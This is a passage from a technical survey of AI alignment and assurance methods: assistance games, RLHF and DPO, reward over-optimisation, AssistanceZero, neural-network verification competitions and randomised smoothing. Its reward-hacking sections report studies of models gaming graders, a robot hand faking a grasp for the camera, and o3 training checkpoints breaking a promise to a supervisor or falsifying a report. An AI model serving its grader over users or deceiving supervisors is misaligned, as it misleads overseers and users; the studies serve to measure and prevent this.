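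A robot that has learned exactly what people want seems not to need an off switch, provided the right goal was among its hypotheses. But a robot can become just as certain when the right goal was never among them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Asking people more questions would improve only its guess about the colour. The objection about vanishing uncertainty is therefore mostly a case of the objection about wrong priors, and nobody knows how to write a prior that is sure to include what people actually value.

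### Why few people used them

Assistance games were also very hard to solve. The original method chose among whole plans for the human, each giving one action for every possible goal, so ten actions and 20 goals produced 10²⁰ plans. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows the goal, and it no longer required her to be rational. Even so, published examples stayed at around ten goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where a robot might collect lemons or gemstones.

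In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly and must learn to understand each other. They give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee: over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the number of possible goals, which is practical for a menu of 50 options but impractical for everything a person might ask a chatbot to write.

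Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that are much easier because the human can reveal the goal with a single well-chosen action, which the robot interprets as a signal of that goal. They tested this on a simple block-building task.

### Human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot, each clip a second or two long, and asked which was better. About 900 answers, given in less than an hour, were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

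The answers train a reward model, a neural network *r* that scores behaviour. Christiano's group fitted it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, the model expects people to choose *A* 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts *r* to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The model's formula for these probabilities is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and κ = 1. Human feedback training adopted that statistical model of human choice and applied it to deliberate comparisons, which are much easier to interpret than behaviour such as a walk through the park.

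Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) soon became the standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate good answers, then collect comparisons, fit *r*, and train the model π to maximise

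$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and π₀ the model before this stage. The second term penalises moving too far from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above is

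$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

which has the same form as the distribution used to steer language models with probabilistic programs. Solving for *r* gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt go into the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can fit π to the comparisons directly:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

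Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The derivation is exact, but it is about maximising *r* and does not show that *r* reflects what people want.

RLHF dropped the robot's continuing uncertainty about the goal. Christiano's group trained several reward models and used their disagreement to choose which clips to show people, but the robot then learned from the average score. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, replacing a distribution over rewards with its average changes nothing for an agent that can't learn more about the reward. But an assistant in conversation with a user can learn more. In the off-switch example, an averaged reward model scores the action at +2, so a system that maximises the score takes it without evaluating the option worth 6.

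Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about chatbots in *AssistanceZero*. Annotators rate single answers, which discourages a model from asking a clarifying question whose benefit comes a turn later. A model can also earn high ratings by fooling annotators. Christiano's group had already seen this when a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

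### Pleasing the grader

A reward model is accurate only near the data it learned from, and hard optimisation pushes a system away from that data. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgment and training smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, the large model's score followed

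$$d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the score peaks at *d* = 5 and by *d* = 10 the whole gain has gone. Bigger reward models delayed the fall.

Others tried to bring uncertainty back by training several reward models and penalising answers on which they disagreed. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, because the reward models shared some errors. Comparing the models in an ensemble of language models also fails to reveal the errors they share.

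Developers can respond to over-optimisation by stopping early or collecting fresh comparisons. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards is harder to deal with. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a random odd number but also contains a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

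Such anecdotes are weak evidence, since a model may follow a grader without mentioning it or mention it without following it. Usually the grader and the developer also want the same thing, and then a model that serves one behaves just like a model that serves the other. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the first style, the measure is

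$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f\;-\;\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers the opposite}$$

In both cases, the other party prefers whatever the grader doesn't. This matters because early trials with only one party in the documents failed, as a model that learned of a fictional EU law favouring some style would conclude that OpenAI's leadership favoured it too.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

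They then repeated the experiment, this time looking at honesty. To finish a coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then use it anyway.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

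In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late model's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so the documents in favour of finishing the task did little to corrupt it. The 9 per cent is more striking, because the model became honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report to regulators.

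The method also passed a reasonable check on models that another laboratory, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for another, which Redwood thought had a weaker tendency to cheat.

This is good evidence that the tendency can grow during reinforcement learning, but it comes from one training run of an old model, and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. The study doesn't isolate the effect of dropping uncertainty about the goal, because nobody has trained a comparable model in an assistance game. The model from late in training does infer a goal from evidence, as the theory of assistance games recommends, but it infers and serves the grader's goal.

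### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues made the most serious attempt to scale up assistance games. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The person and the assistant both get +1 for each correct change to the grid and −1 for each incorrect one.

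An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. It didn't know the plan and got most blocks wrong at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

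AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves. From the game so far, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose its action. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of PPO.

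It needed a realistic simulated person to practise with. Models that built as efficiently as possible were much faster than real people and predicted them poorly. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of five people, whom the researchers had recorded over 18 sessions. The researchers then used it to compare AssistanceZero with two methods that resemble the training of commercial assistants:

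| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Trained to predict builders' actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players gave AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

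The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero. The imitator had only nine sessions with an expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. The comparison also lacked a full RLHF assistant, because it is hard for an annotator to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. Although the assistant can't see the plan, the training program uses it to score every block correctly, and tasks outside Minecraft often have no such plan.

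### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a conversation as an assistance game, in which one LLM plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant has completed it. They argue that the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, since the judge knows the real task. The assistant might still learn to fool the judge, which is the behaviour Højmark and colleagues were looking for.

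Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the theory without any training. Given an ambiguous request, their system, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. An LLM proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It writes candidate questions and simulates the user's answer to each under the different interpretations.
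3. It estimates how much better its final action would be with each answer, and subtracts the cost of bothering the user.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now, and otherwise acts.

In the off-switch example, REVOIR would ask the question if the penalty for asking was less than 4. On a test of household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked for less clarification when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, while the other methods asked for more. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to think, apparently because they used the time to refine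 an answer based on their first interpretation.

This looks like the start of a revival, because LLMs can now propose and compare goals that no programmer could list, but the theoretical guarantee still doesn't hold. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use an LLM's assessment of each interpretation where the theory requires a posterior, and they plan only one question ahead. If the user's real intention isn't among the proposals, the system will pursue the wrong goal, as in the paperclip problem but on a smaller scale.

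Their users were also simulated. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that LLMs trained as assistants imitate users poorly, and that assistants did worse when they talked to a model trained on real users' messages. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained assistants on conversations simulated by hiding parts of a complete specification, but tested them with people.

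In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to make whatever changes the user wants, instead of inferring a goal. This includes leaving important decisions to the user. A simulated programmer solved almost three times as many hard problems with this assistant as with one trained by imitation. Such an assistant doesn't need a prior over goals, but its designers still have to define what it means for a person to be able to do more.

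## Formal verification of neural networks

Assistance games are meant for goals that nobody can write down. Formal verification needs someone to state exactly what a trained network must do. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network does it for every input in some region. If *f* is the network, 𝒳 the region and ψ the required property, the statement to prove is

$$\text{for every } x\in\mathcal X,\quad \psi(f(x))\ \text{holds}$$

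Much of the field grew out of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a lookup table of about two gigabytes, too big for some aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks as an experimental replacement. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

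In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex and ten properties that the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks ought to have. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A simulator could miss a violation of this property even after running a billion such encounters.

A verifier can report that a property is proved, produce a counterexample (an input that violates the property), or stop without an answer. It is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness alone is not much use, since a verifier that always stops without an answer is sound, but an unsound verifier offers no guarantee.

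### Why verification is hard

Most networks that people verify use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Fixing which neurons are on and which are off makes the whole network a linear function, and a typical property is then easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

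Katz and colleagues proved that no shortcut is likely to work in every case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that have resisted one for decades. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the condition "*A* or *B* or not *C*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

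$$\mathrm{ReLU}(C-A-B)$$

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is the number of conditions that fail. The inputs could also be fractions, so one adds *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input *x* between 0 and 1, which is zero only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1. The property "the output is always above zero" is then false precisely when some assignment satisfies every condition, and finding such an assignment is a standard NP-complete problem.

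This is a result about the worst case. Real networks may be much easier, and how much easier is a matter for experiment.

### Bounds and branching

Instead of tracking every combination, most verifiers calculate limits that the output can't exceed. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, records the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. For a layer *y* = *Wx* + *b*, with *W*⁺ and *W*⁻ the positive and negative parts of the weights, the limits are

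$$l_y=W^+l_x+W^-u_x+b,\qquad u_y=W^+u_x+W^-l_x+b$$

Calculating a separate interval for each neuron takes little computation but ignores how neurons depend on one another. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs lie between −1 and 1, one layer calculates *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next calculates *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie in [−2, 2], so intervals give [−4, 4] for *z*. But *y*₁ and *y*₂ can't both be 2, since *x*₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The CROWN method works backwards from the output and expresses it as a linear function of the original inputs. It finds that *z* = 2*x*₁, which gives the exact range, [−2, 2].

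ReLUs make linear bounds inexact too. If a neuron's input *y* can be anywhere between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines:

$$\lambda y\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(y)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

When the bounds are still too loose, a complete verifier uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Suppose that *z* in the example is instead ReLU(*y*₁) + ReLU(*y*₂), and the aim is to prove that it never exceeds 2.5:

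1. Intervals allow 2 for each term, so the upper bound is 4.
2. The upper line for each neuron is (*y* + 2)/2. Adding the two gives *x*₁ + 2, so the bound is 3, which is still too high.
3. The verifier splits on the sign of *y*₁. If *y*₁ is negative, its ReLU is off and the other term is at most 2, which settles that case. If *y*₁ is positive, the bound is still 3.
4. It splits the unsettled case on the sign of *y*₂. If *y*₂ is positive, the output is exactly 2*x*₁, and if *y*₂ is negative, the output is *y*₁. Both are at most 2, so the property holds.

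Three cases were enough here, but at worst the number of cases doubles with each extra neuron. Modern verifiers save time by handling thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. β-CROWN makes this possible by building the condition for each case into the bound calculation, so that the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem every time.

### The annual competition

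According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), researchers had by then used such methods on networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. Almost all of that work was about small changes to images.

Progress since then is easiest to follow through the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020 and traces back to a 2019 workshop, according to its website. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing if it runs out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others get a proportion of that, so a benchmark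 with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

Seven tools competed in 2025. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, came first with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second with 1,430.2.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for July 2026. Thirteen tools entered, and α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 out of 2,400. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,278.6 and gave no wrong answers in that track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The winner of the 2020 competition, nnenum, also from Stony Brook, came eleventh. So AI has made it much easier to write a good verifier, although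 Vibecheck uses the same kinds of bounds and branching as its rivals and faces the same exponential growth.

The table gives the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved on five benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
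| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

The collision-avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how many of its neurons are unstable, meaning they can switch on or off within the input region, and not just on its parameter count. Some problems for VGG-16, the network with the most parameters, let only a single pixel change. Most neurons then stay on or stay off throughout the region, so they are linear and the verifier doesn't need to branch on them. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function,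 which makes it harder to verify.

The type of layer also matters, because transformers, the architecture behind LLMs, contain operations that linear bounds approximate poorly. The transformer score is also lower because the benchmark's designers removed images that basic linear bounds could already handle. The VGG-16 benchmark had only 18 problems, and they were not filtered this way.

The drone networks have just 275 parameters, but the properties are demanding because each requires a controller to bring a drone back towards a stable state from anywhere in a region. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties in 2026.

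### Wrong proofs

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Claimed proofs are harder to check, and the competition has exposed quite a few false ones. In 2025, one benchmark consisted of 50 properties, all false by design, with counterexamples that ordinary attacks would miss. The verifier α,β-CROWN found all 50, but CORA reported proofs of 18 of the false properties and NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12.

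On CIFAR-100 that year, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must have been wrong. NNV's developers say it used exact methods and also, for larger networks, conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

The best transformer result of 2026 is open to a similar doubt. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The benchmark's designers had also removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would rarely have been caught. ACT's result could still be a breakthrough, but the tool gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

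Some errors come from rounding, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. They would eventually like tools to back each claim with a proof that independent software can check.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by adding a penalty for loose bounds during training, so that it learns weights that give tight bounds. This method, called certified training, reduces accuracy. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, a task on which ordinary networks get more than 95 per cent right. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel got about 84 per cent right, and those trained for 8/255 got 57 per cent.

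Verification is becoming a bottleneck even for these networks, as the figures for two versions trained for the smaller change show:

| Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

Even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, verification did not establish which network was more robust. The standard network seems more robust, but if every image that timed out were counted as robust, the wider network would score higher, at 74.6 per cent against 72.6 per cent for the standard one.

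### Transformers and larger networks

Attention layers in a transformer multiply numbers that both depend on the input, which makes their outputs hard to bound tightly. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the same range for their product, even when the two numbers are always equal and the product therefore can't be negative. The bounds get looser with each layer.

Researchers have gradually extended the methods to newer architectures. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes verifiers that enclose the possible values in simple geometric shapes, first POPQORN and Cert-RNN for recurrent networks, an older design for text, and then DeepT for transformers. The NeuralSAT team has since begun work on GPT-style models. The competition's vision transformers are still far smaller than large language models, and GPT-3 has more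 than two million times as many parameters as they do. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify.

Memory is another limit, because a verifier normally has to keep the network's weights and the matrices for its bounds on one processor. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons alone take up about four gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin borrowed two techniques that developers use to train large models on many processors.

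With tensor parallelism, each processor does part of every calculation. Using two processors cut the peak memory of each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To avoid constant communication between processors, the method uses intervals for some of the bounds inside the network. The final bounds were still sound but became very loose in deeper networks. They differed from those computed on a single processor by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and up to 792 for a six-layer one.

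The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. It gave exactly the same bounds as one processor and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. During branch-and-bound, though, the adjustable slopes for each neuron took up most of the memory, and neither technique was designed to divide them. More processors can therefore hold a bigger network, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

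### Proving something about every text

The number of possible text inputs also grows exponentially with their length. LLMs read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 100,000 of them, so there are about 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. A developer who wanted to cover only the rewordings of one 20-word request, with five choices for each word, would still face 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions.

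A verifier can check many alternative wordings of an input at once. An LLM converts each token into a list of numbers, and a single box, which sets a range for each number, can contain all the alternatives. But most points in such a box correspond to no text, and bounds on the model's output that also cover those points will be loose. Splitting the box into smaller ones tightens the bounds, but the number of boxes grows exponentially. An LLM also feeds each token it writes back in as input, so a proof about a whole answer has to cover every sequence of tokens the model might produce.

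The competition's benchmark for text, safeNLP, avoids these problems by verifying something much smaller. One of its networks recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must prove that a network with about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

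In 2026, the leading tools solved all 1,080 problems, finding 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a proof covers a new rewording of a sentence only if the numbers the language model produces for it fall inside the verified box, and a counterexample may not match any real sentence. The guarantee also doesn't cover the language model itself.

### The missing specification

Even with unlimited computing power and a verifier that could handle any LLM, someone would still have to specify a property to prove. The collision-avoidance networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so "do not advise 'clear of conflict' in this region" can be stated mathematically, but nobody has a comparable statement for "do no harm".

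Even for images, researchers usually verify a substitute for the property people want. A self-driving car should recognise every stop sign, but nobody can define the set of all pictures of stop signs. Researchers instead prove that small changes to particular test pictures don't change the network's answer. These proofs don't cover larger changes, such as snow covering the sign.

For an LLM, harmful outputs are also hard to specify. The same paragraph about a toxin may help a doctor treat a patient or help a poisoner choose a dose. Whether it does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, none of which is in the text. A malicious user can also split a dangerous task into questions that are each harmless on their own. If the specification relied on a second network to classify outputs as harmful, that network's errors would carry over into the proof.

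Some useful properties of text are precise, such as "the answer never contains this customer's account number". But a program can check each answer for such a property before the user sees it, which takes far less computation than proving that no possible answer violates it. A proof in advance is worth more where blocking the output isn't safe, as with an aircraft controller, which has to act at every moment.

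### Where people use the guarantee

Verification that provides a guarantee is mostly limited to small networks whose inputs are physical measurements, and much of this work is still research. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, because it expects certification authorities to demand strong evidence before approving machine learning in aircraft. The properties to be verified include monotonicity, meaning that the estimate moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems.

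Another benchmark concerns networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The verifier checks whether the predictions stay within acceptable limits on voltage, generation and the load on each line when demand varies. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems, up from 63 the year before. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that the variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

Controllers raise a further issue because each action changes the next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes a separate contest for verifying a network and the machine it controls as one system. Such a proof depends on a model of the machine. In the drone benchmark, that model is itself a small neural network that approximates the physics of the drone's motion, so a real drone could crash even if the proof were flawless.

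For large networks, testing and adversarial training replaced verification. In adversarial training, a developer searches for a small change to each training image that makes the network fail, then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label. The developer usually finds this change by repeatedly adjusting the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, while keeping them within a permitted range. Developers of LLMs similarly collect prompts that produce dangerous answers and train the model to refuse them.

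The search is a heuristic, so it can miss counterexamples. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used better attacks to break six of nine recent defences against altered images completely and a seventh in part. But the search is quick and works on networks of any size. The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs this search and then tries linear bounds without branching. On the sentence classifiers, it found all 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but only 161 of its 418 proofs. A developer who mainly wants to find faults can get most of the benefit from testing, and the extra computation for verification mostly confirms that the remaining cases are safe.

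## Randomised smoothing and differential privacy

The verifiers in the last section have to track what happens inside a network, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the network's size. Randomised smoothing and differential privacy avoid this by adding random noise. Smoothing adds noise to a network's input and guarantees that small changes to the input won't alter the answer. Differential privacy adds noise during training and guarantees that no single training record has much effect on the finished model. Both proofs depend on the noise and hardly at all on the network, so they apply to networks of any size.

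### Voting over noisy copies

To classify a picture by randomised smoothing, one makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary network and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let *p_A* be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p_B* the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the picture smaller than

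$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the certified radius is

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one value by 0.64, or 100 values by 0.064 each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture, each value changes by less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

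The proof identifies the network that would be easiest to fool. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a network is right on 90 per cent of the noisy copies. In the worst case, it separates the two answers with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size *r* then reduces the 90 per cent to Φ(1.28 − *r*/0.5). This is 75 per cent at *r* = 0.3 and 50 per cent at *r* = 0.64, where the vote is tied. Real networks are usually harder to fool, but someone who knows only the two probabilities can't prove a larger radius.

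Nobody can calculate *p_A* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of the picture, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the limit is only about 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the picture harder to recognise. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while classifying it without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

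On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 49 per cent of the test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-sized ImageNet images. But accuracy on unaltered images was only 67 per cent, and the network had to be trained on noisy images.

### Better models, better certificates

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided the need to train the classifier specially by putting a second network in front of it to clean up the noisy copies. The proof still holds because it makes no assumptions about what happens to a copy after the noise is added. But the second network didn't clean the copies very well, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was only 33 per cent.

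Image generators soon provided a much better denoiser. A diffusion model learns to make pictures by removing noise from them, which is what the first network has to do. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million, without any further training. They ran the diffusion model for a single step because the classifier did worse on pictures that had been through the full process. They suspect that the extra steps destroy information about the original.

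| Method | Accuracy with no attack | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 2 | Certified at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best specially trained models by 2022 | 66 to 68% | 57% | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 83% | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |

The figures are for ImageNet, and the accuracy with no attack is for the version that did best at a radius of 0.5. The ready-made models did much better against small changes, but specially trained networks still did better when the noise was heavy. Three years later, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) further refined the diffusion approach. Larger models make exact verification harder, but they improved this guarantee, even though their developers had built them for other purposes.

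### Adversarial training

The main rival to smoothing is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on altered inputs that it gets wrong. In its usual form, the aim is to find parameters θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

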